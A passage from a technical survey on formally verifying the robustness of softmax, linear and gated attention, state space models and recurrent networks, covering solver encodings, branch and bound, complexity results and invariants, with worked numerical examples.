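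For a verifier, though, the open question matters only when the smallest margin is exactly zero. The margin of a softmax network is continuous, and the bounds on it become exact as the pieces of the input box shrink. Splitting the box finely enough therefore proves the property if the smallest margin is positive and finds a counterexample if it is negative. If it is zero, the search can run forever.

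Allowing a small tolerance removes this case, as *Verisig* (2018) showed for sigmoid networks by recasting them as hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with discrete steps. The recast problem is decidable if the procedure may err when a change of size $\delta$ would alter the answer. According to Isac and colleagues, finding the range of a network's output up to a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. Removing the exponential therefore gives an exact answer in cases where any numerical solver's tolerance would make it inexact anyway.

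### Products in a solver

The mixed-integer linear programs that verify ReLU networks exactly cannot express a product of two continuous variables. Once the integer variables are fixed, the remaining constraints define a polyhedron, and a finite union of polyhedra cannot equal the curved surface $z=xy$.

A product is easy if one factor is either 0 or 1. For $0\leq y\leq u$ and $\delta\in\{0,1\}$, the constraints

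$$z\geq 0,\qquad z\leq y,\qquad z\leq u\,\delta,\qquad z\geq y-u\,(1-\delta)$$

force $z=\delta y$. This helps with quantized networks, which round their numbers to a few bits. If a head rounds its query features to 8 bits, each feature is a sum of eight such $\delta$ variables with fixed coefficients, and all keys can share them. For 64 features that makes 512 variables. Rounding the weights of 100 keys to 8 bits adds 800 more for the products with the values. So a linear program could encode the products of one query with about 1,300 yes-or-no choices, though a narrow input box would fix some of the leading digits in advance. Quantization restores decidability in general, but Sälzer and colleagues found settings in which the problem for quantized encoders is NEXPTIME-hard, a class of problems that provably need exponential time.

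Non-convex quadratic solvers, such as recent versions of Gurobi, accept $z=xy$ directly. They can also handle division by the normalizer, written as $oD=N$, and a product of three factors, written as two products of two. A head with one query, 100 keys, 64 features and values of length 64 then needs 12,800 extra variables, one for each product. Like a branch-and-bound verifier, the solver relaxes each product with the four planes of the McCormick envelope and splits the ranges of the factors until the bound is within its tolerance.

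The same machinery handles another kind of attention without an exponential. Ataei notes that mixed-integer programming finds exact worst cases for sparsemax attention, whose weights are

$$a_j=\max(s_j-\tau,\,0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. In the small head the scores are 1 and 0.2, so $\tau=0.1$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the output is 0.8. There is no division. Longer queries also sharpen the weights, as they do for softmax: once the best score is at least 1 above the next, its key gets all the weight. Sparsemax still compares every query with every key, so it saves no time on long texts. But someone who wants only to be rid of the exponential, and doesn't need the speed, can have that without the recall problems of linear attention.

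### Splitting a ReLU and splitting a product

Branch and bound is done with a ReLU after one split, but splitting a product only leaves two smaller products.

Consider a margin that contains the square of one input:

$$h(t)=t\cdot t-\tfrac23 t+\tfrac19+\delta=(t-\tfrac13)^2+\delta,\qquad t\in[0,1].$$

The true minimum is $\delta$, at $t=\tfrac13$. A verifier that relaxes $t\cdot t$ on a piece $[l,u]$ has the two lower lines $2lt-l^2$ and $2ut-u^2$. On every piece that does not contain ⅓, they give the exact minimum. On the piece that does, with width $w$, they give

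$$\delta-\tfrac29 w^2,$$

because repeated halving of $[0,1]$ always leaves ⅓ a third of the way from one end. For $\delta=0.01$ the proof succeeds after three halvings, at $w=\tfrac18$. For $\delta=10^{-6}$ it takes nine, and for $\delta=0$ it never finishes. A ReLU in the same position would need one split, whatever the value of $\delta$.

One variable is the easy case because only one piece remains after each round. Halving the ranges of $m$ independent factors can produce $2^m$ pieces, yet it reduces the error of each product only to a quarter, or to half if only one of its factors is halved. Splitting into the same number of pieces removes $m$ undecided ReLUs permanently.

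Attention eases this a little. Each query feature appears in a product with every key, so with 100 keys, splitting its range once tightens 100 envelopes. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method that Shi and colleagues published in 2024, benefits from this sharing because it splits the range of a quantity rather than an operation. At each step it has to choose which quantity to split and where.

GenBaB chooses which quantity to split by estimating how much each possible split would raise the verified bound. Computing the new bound in full for every candidate would take too long, so the method recomputes the relaxation only for the operations that use the candidate directly, then uses linear bounds stored during the first pass to carry the result back to the input. An older rule for ReLU networks stopped one layer back and dropped the linear terms. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units,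 the older rule, adapted to sigmoids, verified 34 of 100 hard cases, and the new one verified 57.

GenBaB takes its splitting points from a table it computes once per model, which took about 750 seconds for a vision transformer. Each entry is the point that minimizes the total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides of the split. For a product on its own, that point is the midpoint, because with one plane above and one below, the gap on each side grows with the square of its width. The sum of the two squares is smallest when the widths are equal. The table therefore helps with curves such as the sine, but it helps with products only when a factor also feeds another operation.

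Shi and colleagues tested LSTMs (recurrent networks that multiply their stored state by sigmoid gates) and small vision transformers with softmax attention and ReLU feedforward layers. In the vision transformers, they could also restrict the splits to ReLUs. The table shows the number of verified cases out of at most 100 per model. The last column shows how many cases had no counterexample found by an attack, so no sound verifier could exceed it by much, if at all.

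| Model | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits, 32 units | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, colour images, 32 units | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, colour images, 64 units | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
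| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

In the transformers, nearly all the gain came from splitting ReLUs. Splitting the products, exponentials and divisions as well verified only one or two more cases per model. The LSTMs have no ReLUs, and the method verified only two to five more cases for them within its 300-second limit. Sigmoids alone don't explain this poor result, since splitting raised the number of verified cases for the four-layer sigmoid network from 28 to 58. The products are a likely cause, but the LSTMs also pass their errors from one step to the next, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

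Gated linear attention resembles an LSTM in this respect, because it multiplies a state by gates at each token. Attention with ReLU features has more ReLUs to split than the transformers in the table, but each split only makes a feature linear, and the feature still enters a product.

### The whole network as one polynomial

Instead of splitting, a verifier could solve the network's polynomial equations. With identity features and no normalizer, each output of an attention layer is a sum of query × key × value products, so it is a cubic polynomial in the layer's inputs. Each layer triples the degree, so after $L$ layers it is $3^L$, or 531,441 for 12 layers. ReLU features give a separate polynomial for each pattern of active units, and a normalizer turns the polynomials into quotients of polynomials.

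Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, worked out how hard such equations are. They ask how far an input $\xi$ lies from the decision boundary, the set where two classes have equal scores. If $g$ is the difference of the scores, the nearest boundary point satisfies

$$x-\xi+\lambda\,\nabla g(x)=0,\qquad g(x)=0,$$

which for $N$ input coordinates is a system of $N+1$ polynomial equations in $N+1$ unknowns. Their method, homotopy continuation, starts from a simple system with known solutions, deforms it gradually into this one and follows every solution along the way. The smallest distance among the real solutions is the exact robust radius. It describes a ball, so it proves a box only if the half-width is at most the radius divided by $\sqrt N$.

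The work depends on the number of complex solutions, most of which have no meaning for the network. For a general polynomial of degree $D$ the number is

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}(D-1)^i .$$

The researchers counted the solutions for one layer of unnormalized linear attention followed by a linear readout. The largest counts they found appear beside the count for a general cubic with the same number of inputs.

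| Input coordinates (tokens × dimension) | General cubic | Attention, largest count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

The structure of attention reduces the number of solutions by less than a factor of three at ten inputs, and the number still grows quickly. Two layers give degree 9, for which the formula allows up to 1.4 billion solutions at ten inputs. Alexandr and colleagues found counts well below the formula's upper limit for deep feedforward networks with narrow layers, for instance 36 instead of 52. But a real attention layer takes thousands of coordinates as input, so even a large reduction would leave the method impractical.

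Low-rank heads do better. When the head compressed queries, keys and values to a single dimension, the count never exceeded 20 in these tests, regardless of the number of inputs. The boundary then depends on only a few combinations of the inputs. Such a head could hardly do useful recall, but the result suggests that the ranks of the attention matrices matter more for exact verification than the length of the vectors.

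Training can also lower the number of solutions. On a toy problem with a quadratic feedforward network, a small penalty during training reduced it from 4 to 2. The penalty pushes the network towards a simpler decision boundary, which somewhat limits what it can represent.

### A moving query is hard with or without softmax

Ataei proved that there is a general obstacle to avoiding this growth with better algorithms, even for a single softmax head with two tokens and fixed values. If both tokens can vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query, deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard.

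The proof hides a known hard problem in the score. Take a matrix $Q$ of whole numbers. The query token carries a vector $u$ and the other token a vector $u'$, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. The weights of the head are such that the other token's score is $u\cdot Qu'/T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values in $Q$, and the query token's score for itself is 0. With values 1 and 0, the output is

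$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u\cdot Qu'/T}} .$$

It increases with $u\cdot Qu'$, so finding the largest output means finding

$$M=\max_{u,u'}\;u\cdot Qu' ,$$

which occurs at a corner, where all coordinates are ±1. From any graph one can build a $Q$ for which $M$ is four times the maximum cut, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes. Computing that number is NP-hard.

Approximate verification is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range, even for heads whose score varies over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, because the maximum cut is hard to approximate beyond a ratio of 16/17.

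Ataei proves these theorems only for softmax, but the reduction can be adapted to linear attention. The adaptation below is not in that paper. With identity features and no normalizer, the proof no longer needs the exponential. The other token's weight is $u\cdot Qu'$, and if that token has value 1 and the attending token has value 0, the output is also $u\cdot Qu'$. The largest output is $M$, and deciding whether $M \ge k$ for a given whole number $k$ is NP-hard.

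Approximation is hard too. Changing the sign of $u$ changes the sign of the output, so the output ranges from $-M$ to $M$. An upper bound within 3% of that range would lie between $M$ and $1.06\,M$, which is closer than the factor of $17/16=1.0625$ below which approximating the maximum cut is hard. This argument holds however little the score varies, because shrinking both boxes scales the output and its range by the same factor.

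ReLU features need one more step, because they cannot be negative. Write $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, and choose a vector $r$ with entries so large that $r+Qu'$ and $r-Qu'$ are never negative. Let the query be the pair $(\mathbf 1+u,\;\mathbf 1-u)$ and the key the pair $(r+Qu',\;r-Qu')$. All coordinates are non-negative, so the ReLUs change nothing, and the weight is

$$(\mathbf 1+u)\cdot(r+Qu')+(\mathbf 1-u)\cdot(r-Qu')=2\,\mathbf 1\cdot r+2\,u\cdot Qu' .$$

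The terms linear in $u$ or $u'$ appear once with each sign and cancel, leaving a constant plus twice the hard quantity, so both results carry over. No ReLU in this head is undecided, so the NP-hardness comes from the products.

The normalizer doesn't help either. If the query token's own key is $(c\mathbf 1,\,c\mathbf 1)$ for a positive number $c$, its weight is

$$c\,(\mathbf 1+u)\cdot\mathbf 1+c\,(\mathbf 1-u)\cdot\mathbf 1=2c\,(\mathbf 1\cdot\mathbf 1),$$

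which doesn't depend on $u$. Call this constant $W$ and the other weight $w$. The output $w/(w+W)$ increases with $w$, so finding its maximum is as hard as before. For large $c$ it is almost proportional to $w$, and the hardness of approximation survives as well.

A two-by-two matrix shows what the different relaxations make of such a score:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad u\cdot Qu'=u_1u_1'+u_1u_2'+u_2u_1'-u_2u_2' .$$

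Trying all the signs gives $M=2$. Relaxing the four products separately gives 4, since each can reach 1 on its own. A semidefinite relaxation, which replaces each coordinate by a unit vector and each product by an inner product, gives $2\sqrt2\approx 2.83$. Its bound is never more than 1.783 times the true maximum, for $Q$ of any size. This guarantee applies to the linear head with identity features, whose score has no exponential. The error of separate planes has no such limit. For a 64-by-64 matrix of the same type, the planes give 4,096, while the true maximum is 512.

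These worst cases depend on the shape of the input set. If the two tokens vary in balls centred at zero instead of boxes, the largest value of $u\cdot Qu'$ is the largest singular value of $Q$ times the two radii, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves the question for balls open when there are more keys or the values vary.

Explicit lists of candidates are also easy to handle, and for text they are often the more natural input set. Suppose each of ten words may be replaced by one of eight synonyms, itself included, which gives $8^{10}$ possible sentences, about a billion. A single head can be verified exactly without enumerating them, because once the query word is fixed to one of its eight candidates, the problem separates into one term per key. A softmax head needs 576 scores between the query word and the other nine words, eight more for the query word with itself, and a search for the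 threshold at which the sum of the best terms is zero. The same method works for a linear head with any feature map, provided its normalizer stays positive, because the verifier only evaluates each weight at listed points.

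## Verifying the recurrent form

A verifier can process a linear head token by token, as the program does when it generates text. It keeps bounds on the state $S$ and the vector $z$ and updates them as each token arrives, instead of bounding a weight for every query-key pair. Both forms compute the same function, but the proofs can differ a lot because the verifier bounds different intermediate quantities.

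### Reading the state of the small head

After both tokens of the small head, the state and $z$ are

$$S=(k_{11}-k_{21},\;k_{12}-k_{22}),\qquad z=(k_{11}+k_{21},\;k_{12}+k_{22}).$$

Each key coordinate moves by up to 0.1, so $S$ lies in $[0.6,1.0]\times[-1.0,-0.6]$ and both coordinates of $z$ lie in $[1.0,1.4]$. The query features $q_1$ and $b$ lie in $[0.9,1.1]$ and $[0,0.1]$, respectively.

Without the normalizer, the output is $q_1S_1+b\,S_2$, and interval arithmetic gives $[0.44,1.10]$, which is the true range. The weight intervals of the pairwise form gave the wider $[0.37,1.15]$, and the exact range required the planes for products. The recurrent form helps here because $q_1$ appears once in the formula instead of once per key.

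With the normalizer, the same boxes give a lower bound of $0.44/1.68=0.262$ and an upper bound of $1.10/0.90=1.222$. The upper bound again exceeds 1 because $S$ and $z$ depend on the same key features, and separate boxes don't track this dependence. Sorting the values can't fix the bound either, since the state no longer contains the individual weights.

Clearing the denominator restores the connection in this form too. To prove that the output is at least $\lambda$, the verifier tracks one combined state, $R=S-\lambda z$, with the update

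$$R_t=R_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,(v_t-\lambda),$$

and checks that $\phi(q)\cdot R$ is never negative. In the small head, plain interval arithmetic on $R$ gives $0.44-1.2\lambda$, the same bound that took planes in the pairwise form. Separate boxes for $S$ and $z$ give $0.44-1.4\lambda$, which proves thresholds only up to 0.314 instead of 0.367. The gain comes from collecting terms by query feature, which a verifier can also do in the pairwise form. It also relies on constant values and independent key coordinates, neither of which a trained head has.

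A state box also loses the connection between a query and the keys. In a decoder, each token writes its key into the state and then reads the state with its own query. Suppose a token $x$ in $[0.9,1.1]$ has key feature $x$, query feature $2-x$ and value 1. Its contribution to the unnormalized output is $x(2-x)$, which lies in $[0.99,1]$. A verifier that stores the state as an interval multiplies the key interval $[0.9,1.1]$ by the query interval $[0.9,1.1]$ and gets $[0.81,1.21]$, which is 40 times as wide.

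Bound propagation avoids this by storing each state entry as a linear function of the inputs. With the lower plane for the product, it gets exactly 0.99 in this example. But each function needs a coefficient for every coordinate of every earlier token. With 1,000 tokens of 64 coordinates and a 64-by-64 state, that is about 260 million coefficients for the lower bounds and as many for the upper ones. The verifier therefore loses the fixed memory use that makes the recurrent form attractive.

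### Sums, chains of gates and chains of matrices

How much harder the proof gets with length depends on the update rule. Unrolling the rule over $T$ tokens, with $k_t$ again standing for the key after the feature map, gives

$$S_T=\sum_{t}k_tv_t^\top\qquad\text{(additive)},$$

$$S_T=\sum_{t}\text{Diag}(\alpha_T)\cdots\text{Diag}(\alpha_{t+1})\,k_tv_t^\top\qquad\text{(gated)},$$

$$S_T=\sum_{t}(I-\beta_Tk_Tk_T^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_{t+1}k_{t+1}k_{t+1}^\top)\,\beta_t\,k_tv_t^\top\qquad\text{(delta rule)}.$$

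In all three cases, the head then multiplies the state by $\phi(q)$, so the readout is bilinear whichever rule the designer picks.

The additive rule is the easiest to verify. Each term depends on one token, so if the tokens vary independently, adding the terms' intervals gives the exact interval of every state entry. Errors add up but are not multiplied from step to step, so if each of 1,000 tokens can change an entry by 0.01, the entry can change by up to 10.

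With gates, each state entry follows a recurrence $s_t=\alpha_ts_{t-1}+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the new write. Suppose $\alpha_t$ lies in $[0.85,0.95]$ and $u_t$ in $[0.9,1.1]$. The state settles at $1/0.1=10$ when both are at their midpoints, at $0.9/0.15=6$ when both are at their lowest, and at $1.1/0.05=22$ when both are at their highest. If gates and writes can vary independently, the network can reach both extremes, so a better verifier could not narrow the range.

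The delta rule multiplies the state by a full matrix at each token, which can make boxes much too wide. Suppose there are 64 features, $\beta_t=1$, and every step uses the same unit-length key, with all coordinates equal to $1/8$. The matrix $P=I-kk^\top$ removes the component of the state along $k$, so applying it again changes nothing. If every coordinate of the initial state is uncertain by 1, each is uncertain by 1.97 after one step and still by 1.97 after ten. A verifier that computes a new box at every step multiplies the uncertainty by 1.97 each time, reaching about 875 after ten steps.

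Even one delta-rule write causes some looseness in the small head. The second state entry truly lies in $[-1.53,-0.92]$, whereas interval arithmetic gives $[-1.73,-0.76]$.

Euclidean length is a better measure of error than a box for this rule. When the key has length 1 and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, the matrix $I-\beta kk^\top$ never lengthens a vector, so the chain doesn't amplify an existing error. Uncertain keys still add new error at each token. If a key can turn by an angle $\theta$, the matrix can change by $\beta\sin\theta$, and the added error can be up to that fraction of the state's length. With $\beta=1$ and keys that can turn by one degree, the accumulated error bound equals the length of the state after about 57 tokens.

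### A fixed recurrence and a rotating box

The growth of boxes is easiest to study when the transition matrix is fixed and known, and only the inputs vary:

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t,\qquad s_T=c\cdot x_T .$$

Networks built on such linear updates of a state are called state space models. Unrolling gives $x_T=\sum_jA^jBu_{T-j}$ if the state starts at zero. If every coordinate of every input can move by $\delta$, the output can move by exactly

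$$\delta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\lVert c\,A^jB\rVert_1$$

in either direction, because each input coordinate can take the sign that helps most. Computing this takes one multiplication by $A$ per token.

A stepwise verifier instead computes the smallest box around the state after each token and passes on only the box. Its half-widths $w_t$ follow

$$w_t=|A|\,w_{t-1}+\delta\,|B|\,\mathbf 1,$$

where $|A|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $A$. The minus signs disappear, and with them every cancellation between steps.

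Let $A$ rotate the plane by 45 degrees and shrink it by a factor of 0.9:

$$A=0.9\begin{pmatrix}\cos45^\circ&-\sin45^\circ\\\sin45^\circ&\cos45^\circ\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.636&-0.636\\0.636&0.636\end{pmatrix}.$$

With no further input, a square of states with half-width 1 turns by 900 degrees over 20 steps, which leaves it parallel to the axes, and shrinks to a half-width of $0.9^{20}=0.12$. The stepwise boxes multiply the half-width by $0.636+0.636=1.273$ each time and reach 124 after 20 steps. Each new box encloses a tilted square, so it adds corners that no state reaches, and the next step rotates these corners as if states could reach them.

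The result is similar with steady input noise. With $B=I$, the true half-width is at most $12\,\delta$ at any length, but the half-width of the boxes is $453\,\delta$ after 20 steps and keeps growing.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) proposes certifying such a network by requiring the row-sum norm of $A$, the largest sum of absolute values in any row, to be below 1. For the rotation, this norm is 1.273. When it is below 1, each step shrinks the old box before the new input widens it, and the half-width of the state never exceeds $\delta\lVert B\rVert_\infty/(1-\lVert A\rVert_\infty)$. That part of the argument is correct.

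Thapliyal also calls the stepwise boxes exact, and presents the condition as the exact threshold between networks a verifier can and can't certify. The rotation contradicts both claims. The boxes are exact for each coordinate over a single step but not over a sequence of steps, and the rotation has a bounded output range although its norm is above 1.

The norm doesn't even determine when boxes grow. Consider

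$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

whose row-sum norm is 10.5. Boxes first widen and then shrink, and after 20 steps a half-width of 1 has become 0.0004. In the long run, the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue, determines growth. The true range depends on the spectral radius of $A$, which is 0.9 for the rotation, and the boxes depend on that of $|A|$, which is 1.273. The row-sum norm is at least as large as both, so keeping it below 1 is sufficient but not necessary.

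Thapliyal tested the condition on a toxic-comment classifier with an 8-dimensional state and texts of up to 64 tokens. A training penalty pushed the norm down to 0.999 in one version, while a version trained without the penalty ended at 1.091. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified comments that the boxes certified when every coordinate of every word vector could move by $\delta$.

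| $\delta$ | Norm 0.999 | Norm 1.091 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

One passage of the paper gives 68% instead of 59% for the penalized network. The penalty clearly makes box certification more successful. It's less clear that the penalty makes the network more robust, because the boxes may overstate the range of the unpenalized network much more than that of the penalized one. The closed formula would settle this with little extra computation. The 41% also shows that a norm above 1 doesn't prevent certification when the text is short and the radius small.

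At 64 tokens, the steady-state bound hardly matters either. For a norm of 0.999 it is $1{,}000\,\delta\lVert B\rVert_\infty$, while the bound after 64 tokens is $62\,\delta\lVert B\rVert_\infty$, only slightly less than the $64\,\delta\lVert B\rVert_\infty$ for a state that never decays. The radii are also tiny. In Thapliyal's measurements, a radius of 0.0001 is well below the typical distance between a word and a misspelling of it, and a radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

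In linear attention, requiring the row-sum norm of $A$ to be below 1 conflicts with recall, because it makes every old item fade. The additive state keeps everything, so it has $A=I$, whose norm is exactly 1. But the normalized additive head doesn't need to forget, because its output stays within the range of the values at any length.

### Gates that depend on the input

In gated attention the transition varies with the input as well. For state space models such as Mamba, *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't grow with the sequence. It treats one entry of the state, with an update that mixes the old value and a target $c_t$:

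$$s_t=a_ts_{t-1}+(1-a_t)\,c_t,\qquad 0<a_t<1 .$$

Suppose the state stays within $\pm M$, the perturbation moves each target by at most $\eta$, and it changes the logarithm of the timescale, the rate at which the state forgets, by at most $\rho$. The bound on the change of the state is then

$$\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2).$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a gate of 0.9 may move between 0.890 and 0.909. For $M=1$ and $\eta=0$, the state then changes by at most 0.10, regardless of sequence length. The difficult inputs alternate the target between its two extremes, so that the original run responds faster to one extreme and the perturbed run responds faster to the other.

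Gated linear attention adds each new item $u_t$ in full, without the factor $1-\alpha_t$. Rewriting its update in the form above makes the target $u_t/(1-\alpha_t)$, which is 100 times $u_t$ when the gate is 0.99. The bound still doesn't grow with length, but $M$ grows as the gate approaches 1, so the guarantee is weaker for heads that retain information longer.

The result also applies only to real transitions between 0 and 1. This excludes the newer Mamba-3, whose complex transitions rotate the state, and delta-rule attention, whose transitions are full matrices. The certificates cover one block at a time, and they need an additional allowance for rounding when the program runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

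Verifiers for LSTMs had to bound the same kind of product, a stored value $y$ times a gate $\sigma(x)$. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound $\sigma(x)\,y$ directly instead of relaxing the sigmoid first and the product second. Their verifier, Prover, works in three steps:

1. It samples points in the range of $x$ and $y$ and fits the closest plane below the surface at those points, which is a small linear program.
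2. It finds the largest violation between the sampled points and shifts the plane by that amount, so that the bound is sound. For $\sigma(x)\,y$ the worst violation always lies on the edge of the range, where a formula gives it.
3. It fits four more planes from samples in triangular parts of the range, mixes the five, and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent until the margin is positive.

On a single LSTM cell, the first two steps gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the margin, which was too low for a proof. The mixture raised the bound to 0.01, which completed the proof. Prover also certified speech classifiers with two LSTM layers of 32 units, on recordings that averaged about 15 frames.

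Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together by minimizing a weighted sum of the volume between them and the surface area of the enclosed solid. They report higher certified accuracy than Prover. For a plain product, the two lower planes of the McCormick envelope have the same average error and so give the same volume, which means any preference between them would have to come from the surface term.

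### Unrolling, invariants and splitting

The most direct way to verify a recurrent network is to unroll it. The verifier makes one copy of the network per token, connects the copies in sequence, and treats the result as an ordinary feedforward network. For $T$ tokens, the unrolled network is $T$ times as large, and the worst-case time of exact verification grows exponentially with network size.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, replace the copies by an invariant, a statement about the state that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Their example is a network with one memory unit,

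$$m_t=\text{ReLU}(m_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad m_0=0,$$

whose inputs lie in $[-3,3]$. The property says that the output, which equals $m_t$, stays below 16 for five steps. A candidate invariant is $m_t\leq 3t$. It holds at the start, and if $m_{t-1}\leq3(t-1)$, then $m_t\leq3(t-1)+3=3t$. After five steps the output is therefore at most 15.

Both checks involve a single copy of the network. The tool searches for the invariant's slope automatically, loosening the invariant when the induction fails and tightening it when the property doesn't follow. When several memory units influence each other, the tool finds the slopes jointly with a mixed-integer program.

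The evaluation covered six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with at most 8 memory units per recurrent layer. The tool proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness properties, or 67%, for sequences of 2 to 20 steps. On a smaller network run for 180 steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours. It proved fewer properties for longer sequences because the bounds in its invariants grow in proportion to time, while the actual values usually level off.

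Linear invariants suit additive linear attention much better, because its state is a sum. Suppose a head has one feature, which lies in $[0.9,1.1]$ for every key, and every value lies in $[0.4,0.6]$. After $t$ tokens, $S_t$ lies between $0.36\,t$ and $0.66\,t$, and $z_t$ lies between $0.9\,t$ and $1.1\,t$. The output is $S_t/z_t$, so $t$ cancels and the output lies in $[0.327,0.733]$ at every length.

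An invariant that connects the two sums is better still:

$$0.4\,z_t\leq S_t\leq0.6\,z_t .$$

Each new token adds $\phi(k)$ to $z$ and $\phi(k)\,v$ to $S$, and since the feature is positive, both inequalities remain true. The output therefore always lies in $[0.4,0.6]$, and this interval is exact. The proof covers texts of unlimited length and needs no decay. But it uses only the fact that the head computes an average, so it doesn't show that the head returns the right item. A proof of recall would have to bound how much weight the matching key keeps as other keys arrive, and no fixed bound holds if the text can contain any number of interfering items.

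Branch and bound also works on recurrent networks, but it becomes less effective as sequences get longer. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) first run ordinary bound propagation. If that fails, they split units whose input range contains zero, favoring those with a large estimated influence on the output. They start with earlier time steps so that the tighter bounds carry forward.

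For each test image, presented as a sequence, the perturbation radius was raised until bound propagation failed, and splitting was then tried at that radius. With 128 ReLU units, splitting completed the proof for 25 of 50 images at 8 steps, 22 at 12 steps, 8 at 24 steps and 4 at 32 steps. For small LSTMs at 7 steps, it completed 8 to 15 of 50. Each extra step adds relaxation errors, while the number of splits a verifier can process stays about the same. GenBaB, which also splits products, gained similarly little on LSTMs.

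The additive head avoids part of this problem. An ordinary recurrent network applies its ReLU to the state, so an error made at step 1 passes through every later ReLU. In linear attention, the ReLUs act on the query and key features and the state is only a running sum, so the error from one token's ReLU enters the state once and no later update enlarges it. Gates and the delta rule reintroduce operations on the state.

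### Softmax attention as a recurrent network

Softmax attention has a recurrent form as well, if the query is fixed. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, write the output for the last query $q_n$, with scores $s_i=q_n\cdot k_i$, as

$$f_i=f_{i-1}+\sigma(s_i-g_{i-1})\,(v_i-f_{i-1}),\qquad g_i=\log\big(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{s_i}\big),$$

starting from $f_1=v_1$ and $g_1=s_1$. The number $g_i$ is the logarithm of the running normalizer, and the sigmoid is the new token's share of the total. For a linear head, the same recurrence holds with the share $w_i/D_i$ and the running normalizer $D_i=D_{i-1}+w_i$.

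On the small head, interval arithmetic on this recurrence gives $[0.296,0.865]$ for ReLU features and $[0.168,0.558]$ for softmax, the same bounds as sorting the values. With more tokens, its bounds are looser. For three tokens with values 2, 1 and 0 and weights in $[1,2]$, sorting gives the exact maximum of 1.25, while the recurrence gives an upper bound of 1.333. No weights in this range reach 1.333, because the first two would have to add up to 3 in the second step and 4 in the third.

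The recurrent form is still useful because it can handle edits that change the length of a text. Suppose an attacker may replace one word in "A B", giving "a B" or "A b". A verifier that stores a box of all possible keys so far includes "a" in the first position and "b" in the second, so it also covers "a b", which has two replacements. A recurrent verifier keeps a separate state for each number of edits used so far. The state with one edit used can continue only with the original next word, while the state with none used can continue with either the original or a replacement.

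The researchers' tool, ARC-Tran, combines this bookkeeping with intervals and handles insertions and deletions by computing position information separately from the word. They trained one-layer, two-head transformers on short film-review sentences and allowed up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. ARC-Tran certified 64.8% of the test sentences when they trained with its bounds, compared with 9.1% after normal training and 14.2% after training on adversarial examples. Accuracy on unmodified sentences was similar, at 79.2% with the bounds and 79.9% with normal training.

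The comparison reflects training at least as much as the recurrent form. In an exhaustive test, the normally trained model was right under every allowed edit for 63.3% of sentences, so the verifier missed most of the model's robustness. The model has only one attention layer and no layer normalization, and computing the recurrence takes longer than computing attention in one matrix product.

None of this requires softmax. The bookkeeping could even be simpler for linear attention, because one pass over the text builds $S$ and $z$ for all later queries. ARC-Tran's recurrence includes $q_n$ from the first step, so it has to start again for each new query.

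The exact method for lists of candidate words also extends to such edits, for either kind of attention. For each query that the last position can have, the verifier stores the smallest partial sum of the terms $w_j(v_j-\lambda)$ at each position and for each number of edits used, then compares the smallest total with zero. This handles substitutions, deletions and duplications exactly for a single head, but not for a second layer, where the keys also depend on the edits.

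### Texts of any length

Invariants can cover all lengths when they succeed, which raises the question of whether some algorithm always succeeds. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, studied this for layers of the form

$$h_t=\text{gate}(x_t)\,h_{t-1}+\text{inc}(x_t),\qquad \text{output}_t=\psi(h_t,x_t),$$

where $\psi$ is a ReLU network. They ask whether the model accepts at least one text over a given vocabulary. If "accept" means "violate the property", such a text is a counterexample. The gate is either a fixed matrix or a diagonal matrix that depends on the current token.

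| Restriction | Fixed gate | Input-dependent diagonal gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| At most $n$ tokens, problem size counts $n$ itself | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most $n$ tokens, problem size counts the digits of $n$ | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |
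| $b$ bits, problem size counts $b$ itself | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
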